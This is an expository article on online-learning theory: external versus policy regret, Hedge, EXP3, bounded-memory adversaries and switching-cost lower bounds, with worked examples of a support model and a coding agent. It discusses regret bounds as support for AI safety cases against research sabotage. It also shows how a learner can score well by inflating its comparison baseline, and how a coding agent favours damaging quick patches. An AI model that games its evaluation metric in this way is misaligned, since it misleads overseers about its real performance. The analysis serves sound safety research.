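# Policy regret and comparator classes when a model's actions shape its future inputs

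## Online learning and the ordinary notion of regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that repeatedly act, receive a score and adjust while in use. More commonly, engineers train a system on a fixed dataset and then release it. Researchers judge an online learner by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy in some comparison set, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. A theorem that puts an upper limit on regret is called a regret bound, and some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on such bounds. The theory is simplest when the system's actions don't affect its later inputs. A deployed AI model's actions often do affect them, through its users, the people who rate its work and the data for its next round of training. A regret bound can then hold even if another policy in the comparison set would have done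 much better had the system followed it from the start.

### The repeated game

The basic model is a game of T rounds. In each round the learner, which is the system under study, picks one action from a list. The environment assigns every action a loss, usually a number between 0 and 1. The learner incurs the loss of the action it took, observes some or all of the losses, and updates how it chooses before the next round.

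Suppose a company runs a model that answers customers' questions. Each question is a round, in which the model chooses between two actions, a brief answer and a detailed one. A reviewer assigns a loss of 0 to an answer that resolves the question and 1 to a useless one, and the company retrains the model on these scores. The reviewer is the overseer, which is the person, model or procedure whose judgement supplies the loss.

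How a learner should act depends on how much it finds out in each round. If the model drafts two answers and the reviewer scores both, the learner has full-information feedback, meaning it sees the loss of every action, including the one it did not take. If the reviewer scores only the answer that went out, the learner has bandit feedback. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the difference with investment and medicine. An investor can look up the price of every stock, including those she did not buy, but a doctor sees only how a patient responds to the treatment given, not how the patient would have responded to another. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to try actions that look poor, because otherwise it gets no data about them.

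### What regret compares

No learner can guarantee a low loss on every problem. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) starts with a case where one of two actions is right in each round. If a fair coin decides which, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds. It therefore makes sense to compare the learner's loss with that of an alternative that faced the same rounds.

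The learner is compared against a comparator class, which is a set of policies or action sequences. The smallest useful class for the company's model has two members, "always answer briefly" and "always answer in detail". A larger one might contain a thousand rules that choose between brief and detailed answers based on the question. The class cannot be arbitrarily large, though. If it contained every possible sequence of actions, it would include the one that matched the coin in every round. That sequence has zero loss, so every learner would have an expected regret of T/2.

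External regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed comparator, with the history that the learner produced left unchanged:

R_T = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − min over c of Σ ℓ_t(c)

Both sums run over rounds t = 1 to T. Here a_t is the learner's action in round t, and ℓ_t(c) is the loss assigned to comparator c in that round. When the learner randomises, theorems usually concern the expected value of R_T.

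The literature calls whatever produces the losses the adversary, even where it has no hostile purpose. An oblivious adversary is one whose losses do not depend on the learner's past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as a function f_t of all the actions so far, and call the adversary oblivious if

f_t(x_1, …, x_t) = f_t(x′_1, …, x′_{t−1}, x_t)

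for every choice of earlier actions. Swapping the past for a different one changes nothing; only the current action counts. A small investor faces roughly this situation, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, point out, because her trades are too small to move the market. Oblivious does not mean gentle. The losses may be as awkward as anyone can make them, and whoever sets them may know the learner's algorithm in full. The one thing they cannot depend on is which actions the learner actually took.

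Against an oblivious adversary, the second sum is exactly the loss the comparator would have incurred in the learner's place. The external regret R_T is therefore how much lower the learner's total loss would have been if it had followed the best comparator from the start.

The goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. Regret of √T, for example, is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, or 0.01 and then 0.001 per round. If regret is T/10, the learner stays an average of 0.1 per round worse than the best comparator, however long it runs.

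### Hedge, step by step

The obvious method, taking whichever action has the smallest total loss so far in each round, can fail badly. Lecture slides on *online learning* give an example with two actions. The first round puts the second action slightly ahead, and the losses then alternate so that the current leader is always the wrong choice. Over T rounds, the method loses at least T − 1, while the better fixed action loses at most T/2. The learner has to randomise, because anyone who knows a deterministic rule can work out its next action and put the loss there.

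Hedge, also known as exponential weights, does this with very little machinery. Freund and Schapire described it under that name in the 1990s, after closely related work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth. It keeps one weight for each comparator and runs as follows:

1. Give every comparator a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a comparator with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and take the action it recommends.
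3. Observe the losses of all comparators.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), and go back to step 2.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the weights respond to losses. This example uses η = ln 2, about 0.69, so a loss of 1 halves a weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged. The company's model plays three rounds, in which the brief answer is right twice and the detailed answer once. Each pair in the table lists the brief answer first.

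| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1, 1/4 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1, 0 | 0.80 |

After two rounds in which the brief answer does well, Hedge chooses it with probability 4/5, and in the third round it incurs a loss. The weights end at 1/2 for brief and 1/4 for detailed, so a fourth round would start with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Hedge's expected total loss is 1.63. "Always brief" loses 1 in total and "always detailed" loses 2, so the expected external regret is 0.63.

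The proof that this works for any losses at all follows the total weight, which in the example goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 0.75. Whenever Hedge expects a large loss, much of the weight sits on comparators that are about to shrink, so the total drops quickly. Yet the total can never drop below the weight of the best comparator, here 1/2. A learner that kept losing heavily while one comparator did well would need the total to be smaller than one of its own parts. Written out for N comparators, the two facts give

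expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2

The first term accounts for regret from starting without knowing which comparator is best, and it shrinks as the learning rate η increases. The second accounts for regret from overreacting to single rounds, and it grows with η. Setting η = √(2 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(2T ln N). For two comparators and three rounds, the bound is 2.04, well above the 0.63 in the example.

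### The bound at 10,000 rounds

The bound becomes informative over longer runs. At T = 10,000 with two comparators, it is about 118, or 0.012 per round. On the alternating losses, follow-the-leader then loses at least 9,999, the better fixed action loses at most 5,000, and Hedge loses at most about 5,118 in expectation.

The regret bound grows slowly with the number of comparators. With a thousand of them it rises to about 372, and with a million to about 526, or 0.053 per round. Computation grows much faster, because Hedge as written keeps a separate weight for each comparator. If the comparators are the possible routes through a road network, an example from *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A plain list of weights then becomes unmanageable long before the regret bound becomes too large to be useful.

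A more careful analysis halves all these figures. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) quotes the sharper bound, √((T/2) ln N), which needs a learning rate twice as high. The learner also doesn't need to know T in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) states that a learning rate that shrinks over the rounds gives a bound of the same order at every T simultaneously.

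No algorithm can improve on a worst-case regret of √(T ln N) by more than a constant factor. Suppose a fair coin sets every loss to 0 or 1, independently for each comparator and round. Any learner then has an expected total loss of T/2, and so does any comparator chosen in advance. But the best of the N comparators in hindsight has a total loss below T/2 by roughly √((T/2) ln N) when N and T are large. This gap is the learner's expected regret, and no algorithm can avoid it because past losses give no information about which comparator will do best in later rounds.

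Bandit feedback makes the bound worse. The standard algorithm, EXP3, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that action, and assigns 0 to all the others. If an action taken with probability 1/5 suffers a loss of 1, the estimate is 5. Since this happens one time in five, the estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot. For K actions the bound becomes √(2KT ln K), larger than Hedge's by a factor of √K. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 167 for two actions and about 11,750 for a thousand. The second figure exceeds 10,000, the most any learner could lose, so with a thousand actions the bound guarantees nothing at that horizon.

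The regret bound is much smaller when a large comparator class chooses from a short list of actions. For N policies that each recommend one of K actions, EXP4, a relative of EXP3, has a regret bound of √(2KT ln N). The company could compare its model with a thousand rules for choosing between brief and detailed answers, score only the answers it sends, and still have a bound of about 526.

These bounds all limit total regret. A regret of 118 could accumulate in small amounts over 10,000 rounds, or it could come from 118 consecutive rounds of complete failure followed by a recovery.

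### Why the bounds attract people who want safety guarantees

Most guarantees about learned systems assume that new cases come from the same source as the test cases, so that a system that did well in testing will also do well in use. Nobody can vouch for that assumption when an AI model is deployed, because customers change, tasks get harder, and some users look for inputs on which the model fails. The Hedge bound assumes no probability distribution over inputs and holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1 that an oblivious adversary could fix in advance.

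The essay *Online guarantees and AI control* considers guarantees of this kind for a related reason. Working out in advance what could be built from an AI that "predicts well" requires a definition of predicting well, and an online guarantee provides one precise enough to reason with.

Regret bounds have a more recent use in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research. The agent learns to be honest by debating another AI system in front of a human judge, and the developer keeps training it throughout deployment. One of the argument's four claims is that this continued training will keep the agent's error rate below a set level, and regret bounds provide the mathematical support for that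 claim. Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone could make a strong argument from the sketch today.

Whether a bound of this kind is useful depends partly on whether the data would have been the same under the comparator, which the mathematics does not establish. Suppose that brief answers leave some customers puzzled, and that they write again the next day, more irritated. The records of a model that mostly answered briefly will then be full of complaints that "always detailed" would never have received. External regret can still be calculated, but it scores "always detailed" on a history that this policy would not have created. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) notes that regret has a much clearer meaning as a benchmark when the adversary is oblivious. Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret, which lets the environment react to the comparator too.

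The other condition is that some comparator performs well. Suppose that detailed answers are right for the first 5,000 questions and brief ones for the last 5,000. The two fixed policies, always detailed and always brief, each lose 5,000, so a model that gets half its answers wrong has zero regret, although a policy that switched after question 5,000 would have lost nothing. A larger class would fix this if its designers thought to include the switching policy. The same problem applies to honesty. If no policy in the class reports what the system has grounds to believe, low regret against that class is no evidence that the learner does.

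## Why external regret misleads when the environment reacts

When losses depend on past actions, external regret charges each comparator for the consequences of a history that it would not have produced.

### Two formulas that differ in one term

As before, f_t(a_1, …, a_t) is the loss in round t, with the current action last. The notation covers any reaction to the learner's behaviour, such as customers who leave or software that becomes harder to change. Arora and colleagues point out that one can treat the adversary as fixing all these functions before the first round, because each function contains the response to every possible history.

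With comparators that repeat a single action c, the two kinds of regret are:

External regret = Σ f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a_t) − min over c of Σ f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, c)

Policy regret = Σ f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a_t) − min over c of Σ f_t(c, …, c, c)

The first sum, the learner's actual loss, is the same in both formulas. In the second sum, external regret keeps the learner's past actions and replaces only the current one, while policy regret replaces the past actions as well. Policy regret is therefore the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best comparator would have incurred if the learner had played it from the start and the environment had reacted to it. If the comparator changes its action over time, its sequence c_1, …, c_t replaces the repeated c. The two formulas are equal against an oblivious adversary. Merhav and colleagues had already proved bounds on policy regret in 2002,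 but the 2012 paper named it and argued that the usual definition fails.

When the environment reacts to the learner, the baseline in external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays different actions but the environment responds as if it had played the original ones. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) calls the resulting quantity "hardly interpretable" when the adversary adapts.

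External regret is the learner's loss minus a baseline, so a learner can reduce it by lowering its own loss or by raising the baseline. Suppose that one action always gives every action a loss of 1 in the following round. A learner that repeats it loses 1 per round from the second round on, but so does every comparator scored on the same history, and external regret stops growing. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". This can happen without any intent. A proof of low external regret doesn't show whether the learner lowered its own loss or raised the baseline.

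### The patch example

A coding agent works through a series of tasks in one code base. In each round it chooses between a proper fix, with a loss of 0.3, and a quick patch, with a loss of 0.2. A patch leaves the code worse, so the loss in the next round is 0.5 higher, whichever action the agent takes. The memory bound m, the number of past actions on which the loss may depend, is 1.

| Previous action | Loss of a fix now | Loss of a patch now |
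|---|---|---|
| Fix | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Patch | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In either row, patching loses 0.1 less than fixing. But an agent that always patches loses 0.7 per round after the first, and one that always fixes loses 0.3.

Over 1,000 rounds, always patching has a total loss of 699.5. External regret compares this with the loss from substituting a fix in each round while leaving the history of patches unchanged. From the second round on, each substituted fix has a loss of 0.8 because the code has just received a patch, which brings the total to 799.5. No fixed action does better than patching on this history, so the external regret is zero. Always fixing from the start would have had a total loss of 300, so the policy regret is 399.5.

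External regret is just as misleading about the agent that always fixes. On its clean history, a patch would incur a loss of 0.2 in every round, for a total of 200, so the agent's external regret is 100. That total is unattainable because the baseline counts the savings from 1,000 patches but ignores the damage they would cause.

Hedge, the algorithm that shifts weight towards actions with low past losses, mostly chooses the wrong action, the patch. Its bound on expected external regret still applies, because the proof doesn't depend on how each round's losses arise. The patch's loss is 0.1 lower than the fix's in every round, so with the learning rate that the bound recommends for 1,000 rounds, Hedge makes about 820 patches and 180 fixes on average.

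| Agent | Expected loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | 699.5 | 0 | 399.5 |
| Always fixes | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Runs Hedge | 628 | 18 | 328 |

Full-information feedback doesn't help Hedge, because it gives the loss of a fix only for the code as it stood in that round, which is 0.8 after a patch. Hedge never observes the loss of 0.3 that a fix has in code that has only ever received fixes.

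In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) study a practical version of this problem. Before each task, a selector picks a configuration for their coding agent, consisting of instructions and model parameters. The workspace persists between tasks, so each configuration inherits the code that earlier ones left. Kim, Park and colleagues show that the gap between external and policy regret can be almost as wide as losses between 0 and 1 permit. In their example with two configurations, one sequence of choices over T rounds has zero external regret and a policy regret of T − 1. In their controlled experiments, switching configurations less often lowered the loss when histories produced by a mix of configurations were harmful, and raised it when they were beneficial.

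### An environment that never forgets the first action

Policy regret is the more meaningful measure, but Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep it low in every environment. For any learner, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Any learner, randomised or not, takes some action y in the first round with probability p > 0. Suppose every action has loss 0 in round one, and from round two on, every action has loss 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is then p(T − 1). Repeating any action other than y from the start would have given a total loss of 0, so the expected policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

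With two actions, the adversary can choose y to be the likelier one, so that p is at least 1/2 and the regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Kim and colleagues derive the same figure for a selector with two configurations. Spreading the first choice over many actions lowers p, to 0.001 with a thousand equally likely actions, but the adversary can reverse the rule and spare only the action that the learner is least likely to take first. A learner with a thousand actions then loses at least 99.9% of the T − 1 remaining rounds in expectation, while the comparator that repeats the spared action loses none.

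Every learner has zero external regret in this environment. In each round after the first, all actions have the same loss, so switching actions in any one of those rounds would not change that round's loss. A learner that loses 1 in almost every round therefore has the same external regret as one that loses nothing.

The theorem depends on the learner not knowing in advance which first action is harmless. The adversary in the proof is built around the learner's own first move, and a learner with that knowledge would avoid the loss. The theorem also depends on a consequence that never fades. This is an extreme case of a trap, a situation in which no later behaviour can recover an avoidable loss. If actions stop affecting the environment after a fixed number of rounds, the learner can achieve sublinear policy regret by mini-batching, which means holding each action for a block of rounds. Even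 with unlimited memory, sublinear policy regret can be possible if old actions matter less and less. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, against opponents with bounded memory whose responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy, and extends the analysis to memory that fades geometrically.

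A standard algorithm can also fail when its actions have no permanent consequences. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that simulates EXP3, the version of Hedge for bandit feedback, and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 will take it next. EXP3's probabilities drift towards uniform, so with K actions it loses about 1/K per round indefinitely. If the learner repeated one action instead, the simulated EXP3 would shift probability away from that action as its losses accumulated, and the learner's loss per round would tend to zero.

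### When one kind of regret rules out the other

No algorithm can keep external regret low in all environments and also keep policy regret low wherever that is possible, because the two goals conflict in the patch example. Each fix adds 0.1 to external regret, because a patch in that round would have had 0.1 less loss. Each patch adds 0.4 to policy regret, because it reduces loss by 0.1 now and increases it by 0.5 in the next round. (A patch in the last round is an exception, as the increase falls after the end.) The agent either fixes or patches in every round, so to keep external regret below 10 over 1,000 rounds, it must make fewer than 100 fixes and more than 900 patches, which gives it a policy regret of about 360 or more.

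Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible even when the environment's memory is short. They construct environments in which any sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other. In the simplest version, which counts gains instead of losses, a player chooses between actions 0 and 1 and earns something only if its previous two actions were both 1. In that case, it earns 1/2 for playing 1 again and 1 for switching to 0. Playing 1 in all T rounds earns about T/2. With that history held fixed, playing 0 would have earned 1 in nearly every round, so external regret is also about T/2.

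A later claim in the paper's proof, that a player with sublinear external regret must earn almost nothing per round, is too strong. A player that repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 has no external regret and earns T/3. The theorem still holds, because the player would have earned T/6 more by playing 1 throughout.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which players with low external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they get 0.6 each. Their external regret then grows linearly, because each could have gained by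 defecting in any one round if the other had not responded.

In these environments, any algorithm with provably sublinear external regret has linear policy regret. A designer therefore cannot treat policy regret as a stricter form of external regret to adopt as an extra precaution.

### Opponents that also learn

The environments in these proofs are arbitrary functions with no goals. The 2018 paper also considers a two-player game in which the second player uses a learning algorithm to pursue its own payoffs. The conflict disappears in that game, at least under the definition of policy regret that Arora and colleagues use for that result.

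The key property is stability, which measures how far an algorithm's choice probabilities move when its observations from the last m rounds are changed. An algorithm is stable to degree S(T) if these movements add up to at most S(T) over all T rounds. For Hedge and EXP3 with a learning rate of about 1/√T, the total is of order m√T, because one changed observation moves their probabilities by order 1/√T, and m changed observations move them by about m/√T in each round.

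Suppose the learner and its opponent both use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret. If the learner had acted differently over the last m rounds, the opponent's action probabilities in the current round would barely have changed. The comparator would therefore have faced almost the same opponent behavior as the learner, so external and policy regret are nearly equal. Policy regret is at most the learner's external regret plus a constant times S(T). For Hedge against Hedge, this bound is of order m√T, which is sublinear when m is constant.

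But this version of policy regret replaces only the learner's last m actions. The baseline in round t is f_t(a_1, …, a_{t−m}, c, …, c), which keeps the learner's earlier history. That history makes no difference if the loss depends only on the last m actions. It can matter against an opponent running Hedge, because Hedge's weights depend on all previous rounds.

In a variant of the patch example, the extra loss of 0.5 comes from an audit, and a client decides in each round whether to audit the agent's work. The client does better by auditing patches but not fixes, and both the client and the agent run Hedge. Patching still gives the agent 0.1 less loss than fixing whether or not the client audits, so the agent moves towards patching, the client moves towards auditing, and the agent's loss approaches 0.7 per round. If the agent had switched to fixes for only the last ten rounds, the client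 would still be auditing with almost the same probability, and the agent's loss would be nearly 0.8 per round. Its policy regret is therefore small under the truncated definition. If the agent had made fixes from the start, the client would have learned not to audit, and the agent's loss would have approached 0.3 per round. Compared with that history, its regret is close to 0.4 per round.

Liu and colleagues object to the m-round memory bound in the 2002 and 2012 papers for a similar reason. In a repeated game, a first-round deviation can change what the opponent sees, and so how it plays, long after m rounds have passed. They also object that the 2018 paper's comparators only repeat one action, which excludes strategies such as tit-for-tat, and that the paper assumes opponents whose strategies are insensitive to recent history. Their own measure, Repeated Policy Regret, allows comparators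 that respond to the other players and change over time. It grows linearly in the worst case, so they restrict how much the comparator may vary and how much the strategies may depend on distant history.

### Policy equilibria

It has been known for decades that when learners with low external regret play each other, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that no player would gain by switching to one fixed action, provided the others carried on as before. We can also ask what learners with low policy regret end up doing when they play each other.

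Arora and colleagues replace that proviso, which repeats the assumption behind external regret. In the simplest case, they describe each player by a function from the other's last action to a reply. A probability distribution over pairs of such functions determines how play moves from one pair of actions to the next, and so what the long-run mix of actions can be. If the first player switches permanently to a fixed action a, the second player keeps the same reply functions, but they now respond to a, so the long-run mix changes. The original distribution is a policy equilibrium if it has a long-run mix that gives each player at least as high a payoff as any such switch would, taking into account the other player's replies to the switch.

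Their example resembles the patch example. The first player chooses a or b, and the second chooses c or d. If the second plays c, the first earns 3/4 from a and 1 from b. If the second plays d, the first earns nothing. The second player always earns 1, and it plays c after a and d after b. If the first player always plays a, it earns 3/4 every round once the second player starts answering with c. Switching to b would earn 1 for one round and nothing after that. Always playing a is therefore part of a policy equilibrium, in which the players settle on a and c. It is not part of a coarse correlated equilibrium, because b would earn 1 if the second player kept playing c.

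Arora and colleagues prove that play with sublinear policy regret, in the truncated sense, converges to the set of policy equilibria. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but the example shows that the converse is false. The larger set can include outcomes in which a player benefits from restraint only because the other player responds to it. It also contains every outcome that learners with low external regret can reach, so low policy regret in this sense does not guarantee that the players find the better outcome.

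*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* shows that minimising policy regret generalises the search for a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose an opponent ignores the past and answers each of the learner's policies with the response that is worst for the learner. The best fixed policy is then the one with the best worst case, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the learner's part of a Nash equilibrium.

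### Weak reactions

If an environment hardly reacts, external regret may seem good enough, and there is a condition under which it is. Suppose that replacing the learner's entire past with the comparator's own never changes the comparator's loss in a round by more than ε. Over T rounds the two baselines then differ by at most εT, so

policy regret ≤ external regret + εT

At T = 10,000 with two comparators, Hedge's bound on external regret is 118. If ε is 0.01, policy regret is at most 218, or about 0.022 per round, which may be acceptable. However, the added term grows linearly with T, so running the system for longer drives Hedge's contribution to the per-round bound towards zero but does not reduce the 0.01.

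Whether an ε is small enough depends on the gap between the actions' immediate costs. Suppose the extra cost after a patch in the earlier example is changed from 0.5. If it is below 0.1, always patching costs less than always fixing, and both measures favour it. If it is 0.15, always patching costs 0.35 per round and always fixing costs 0.3, yet external regret still favours the patch. A reaction of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to reverse the ranking of the two policies because the immediate advantage of patching is only 0.1.

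Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose each patch adds only 0.001 to the loss in every later round, up to a ceiling of 0.5. A tester who changed a single action and watched the next round would find a difference of 0.001 and might conclude that the environment is effectively oblivious. But an agent that patches in all 1,000 rounds reaches the ceiling halfway through and loses about 575 in total, compared with 300 for always fixing. Its policy regret is about 275, while its external regret is zero. The ε in the inequality refers to changing the whole history, so here it is 0.5, and an experiment that changes one action at a time cannot measure it.

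External regret is no more reliable when the environment's reaction is brief than when it lasts. In the original patch example, each patch affects only the next round, and Hedge still has a policy regret of 328. But a brief reaction does allow a different algorithm. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of Hedge that seldom switches and updates on the loss each option would have incurred if the learner had used it throughout. With two options and a one-round reaction, their bound on policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 56. After every round, the method needs a score for each option on the history that option alone would have produced. For the coding agent, that means maintaining two separate copies of the code base, one that has never received a patch and one that has received only patches.

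## Bounded memory, switching costs and the T^(2/3) rate

Low policy regret becomes achievable when each action stops affecting the losses after a fixed number of rounds. Arora and colleagues call an adversary m-memory-bounded if the loss in any round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it:

f_t(x_1, …, x_t) = f_t(x′_1, …, x′_{t−m−1}, x_{t−m}, …, x_t)

for every choice of the earlier actions. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and the patch example has m = 1. The adversary that bases every loss on the learner's first action has no finite m, which is why it can force linear policy regret. A memory bound limits only how far back the loss can depend on the learner's actions. The losses themselves may still change arbitrarily from one round to the next.

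Even a short memory makes the best achievable regret grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T in most cases. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Holding each action for a block of rounds

Mini-batching converts an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. It works as follows:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
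2. At the start of each block, get an action from the algorithm and take it in every round of the block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if it were the loss of a single round.

In 2002, Merhav and colleagues published an algorithm with policy regret of order T^(2/3) with full information. Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that the block method achieves the same rate with bandit feedback, and that it works with any bandit algorithm that has sublinear external regret.

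In the patch example, blocks of two rounds are enough to make the proper fix look better than the patch. The table gives the average loss over a block.

| Previous block | Two fixes | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Patches | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Fixing now has 0.15 less loss than patching in both rows, whereas in a single round it had 0.1 more. This is because the loss from the second patch in a block includes damage caused by the first. With blocks of τ rounds, fixing has 0.4 − 0.5/τ less loss per round than patching, which approaches the long-run difference of 0.4 as τ grows.

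If Hedge received both averages after every block of two, it would make about 171 patches in 1,000 rounds instead of 820, and its policy regret would fall from 328 to about 68. But full-information feedback doesn't include both averages, because it gives the loss of each fix only for the current code. The agent can learn the loss from two fixes in a row only by making them, so the method uses a bandit algorithm.

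### Deriving the bound

Let R(J) be an upper bound on the base algorithm's external regret over J rounds against an adaptive adversary. With blocks of length τ, the algorithm makes T/τ decisions, each of which applies for τ rounds. Its external regret over all T rounds is therefore at most τR(T/τ).

This figure compares the learner with a fixed action y that takes over at the start of each block, after the learner's own history. For the first m rounds of the block, the learner's earlier actions can still change the loss of y, by at most 1 per round. After that, the last m actions are all y, so the loss is exactly what it would have been if the learner had played y from the start. The baseline is thus wrong by at most m per block, or Tm/τ in total. If τ does not divide T, fewer than τ rounds remain at the end, and they add at most τ. Together:

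policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks increase τR(T/τ) because the algorithm has fewer decisions to learn from, but they reduce Tm/τ because there are fewer block starts. If R(J) = CJ^q for some constant C, both terms grow at the same rate when τ is proportional to T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the policy regret is then of order T^(1/(2−q)). For EXP3, q is 1/2, so the blocks grow as T^(1/3) and the regret as T^(2/3). For bandit problems with a continuous range of actions and convex losses, Arora and colleagues start from an algorithm with external regret of order T^(3/4) and obtain policy regret of order T^(4/5).

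The increase is large in practice. Arora and colleagues use the bound √(7KT ln K) for EXP3 against adaptive adversaries, which is looser than the one given earlier for oblivious adversaries. With two actions, a memory of one round and T = 1,000,000, their formula for block length gives about 47 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then roughly 42,700, or 0.043 per round, with about 21,400 from the base algorithm and about 21,300 from the block starts. The bound on external regret for plain EXP3 is about 3,100, or 0.003 per round. Reducing the bound to 0.01 per round takes about 97,000 rounds for external regret and about 78 million for policy regret.

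The learner can use blocks of 47 without knowing m, as long as m is below 47, but the bound gets worse as m grows and is about 234,000 at m = 10. A designer who knows that m is 10 can lower the bound to about 87,000 by using blocks of about 345 rounds. When the block length is chosen to suit m in this way, the bound grows only with the cube root of m.

A learner that knows m can also ignore the first m losses in each block. The remaining losses don't depend on earlier blocks, so the base algorithm only needs a guarantee against oblivious adversaries. In the patch example with blocks of two, the agent would then learn from a loss of 0.3 for fixing and 0.7 for patching, which are the true long-run losses.

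Comparators may also change actions. If a comparator can change its action up to s times, each change can invalidate the comparison in at most one block, so the bound rises by at most sτ. The base algorithm must also have low external regret against comparators that switch. The company in the first example could then compare its model with one that gives detailed answers for the first half and brief ones for the second, while still accounting for the customers' reactions.

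### A random walk that hides the better action

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could keep policy regret near √T. In 2013, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no algorithm can with bandit feedback, even when the environment reacts very simply. They used an oblivious adversary with switching costs, which adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever its action differs from the previous one. An investor who pays a commission on each trade faces a similar cost. The adversary's memory is one round, and a comparator that repeats one action never incurs the added loss.

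The construction has two actions. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk that moves up or down each round by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The loss of action 2 follows the same path, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A fair coin flip before the first round decides the direction. If T is a million rounds, the shift is 0.01.

A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk, which looks the same whichever action is better. It gains information only when it switches, because the change in loss it then observes is a random step plus or minus 0.01. Distinguishing +0.01 from −0.01 in noise of size 1 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, each of which adds 1 to the learner's loss. A learner that switches much less often is practically guessing, so it will choose the worse action about half the time and lose about 5,000 over the million rounds. In both cases the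 regret is of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 here. A wider gap would take fewer switches to detect, and a narrower one would add less loss per round.

The construction has a flaw: its losses follow a random walk, which can leave the range from 0 to 1 that online learning theory normally requires. A random walk of a million steps typically ends about 1,000 away from where it began. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues relaxed the requirement, allowing losses to drift as long as the losses within a round stay close together. The T^(2/3) rate might therefore have been a product of the unusual losses.

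In *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2014), Dekel, Koren and colleagues proved the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with losses between 0 and 1. They needed losses that stay in this narrow range but reveal little to a learner that seldom switches. Losses that are independent from round to round would not work, because a learner could take action 1 for a long stretch, switch once, take action 2 for a long stretch, and compare the averages.

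Their solution is a multi-scale random walk. Each round's value equals the value of an earlier round, called its parent, plus a new random step. The parent's number is the round's number in binary with the last 1 changed to a 0. Round 7 is 111, so its parent is round 6 (110), whose parent is round 4 (100), whose parent is the starting point, 0. Each value therefore includes as many random steps as its round number has 1s in binary. For a million rounds that is at most 20, so with small steps the losses are likely to stay between 0 and 1.

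A switch is informative about a later round only if that round's parent came before the switch. At most 20 rounds after any given point have a parent before it, so one switch gives the learner only a few useful comparisons, and the learner needs many switches to find the better action.

With K actions, the minimum regret in this problem is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the block method matches it up to logarithmic factors. These results establish how the regret grows, but they leave its size at a given horizon largely undetermined. For two actions and a million rounds, the explicit lower bound in the proof by Dekel and colleagues is about 6, while the upper bound for EXP3 run in blocks is about 43,000.

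### When seeing every loss does not help

Switching costs are much less harmful with full information. The learner sees the losses of both actions whichever one it plays, so it can identify the better one without switching. The algorithm Follow the Lazy Leader keeps both its regret on the underlying losses and its expected number of switches to order √T, so its policy regret, including switching costs, is also of order √T.

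It would be natural to conclude that a learner with full information can handle any short memory by changing its action less often. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that this is false with a memory of two rounds. They postponed each loss in the bandit problem by one round:

f_t(x_{t−2}, x_{t−1}, x_t) = ℓ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) + (1 if x_{t−1} ≠ x_{t−2}, otherwise 0)

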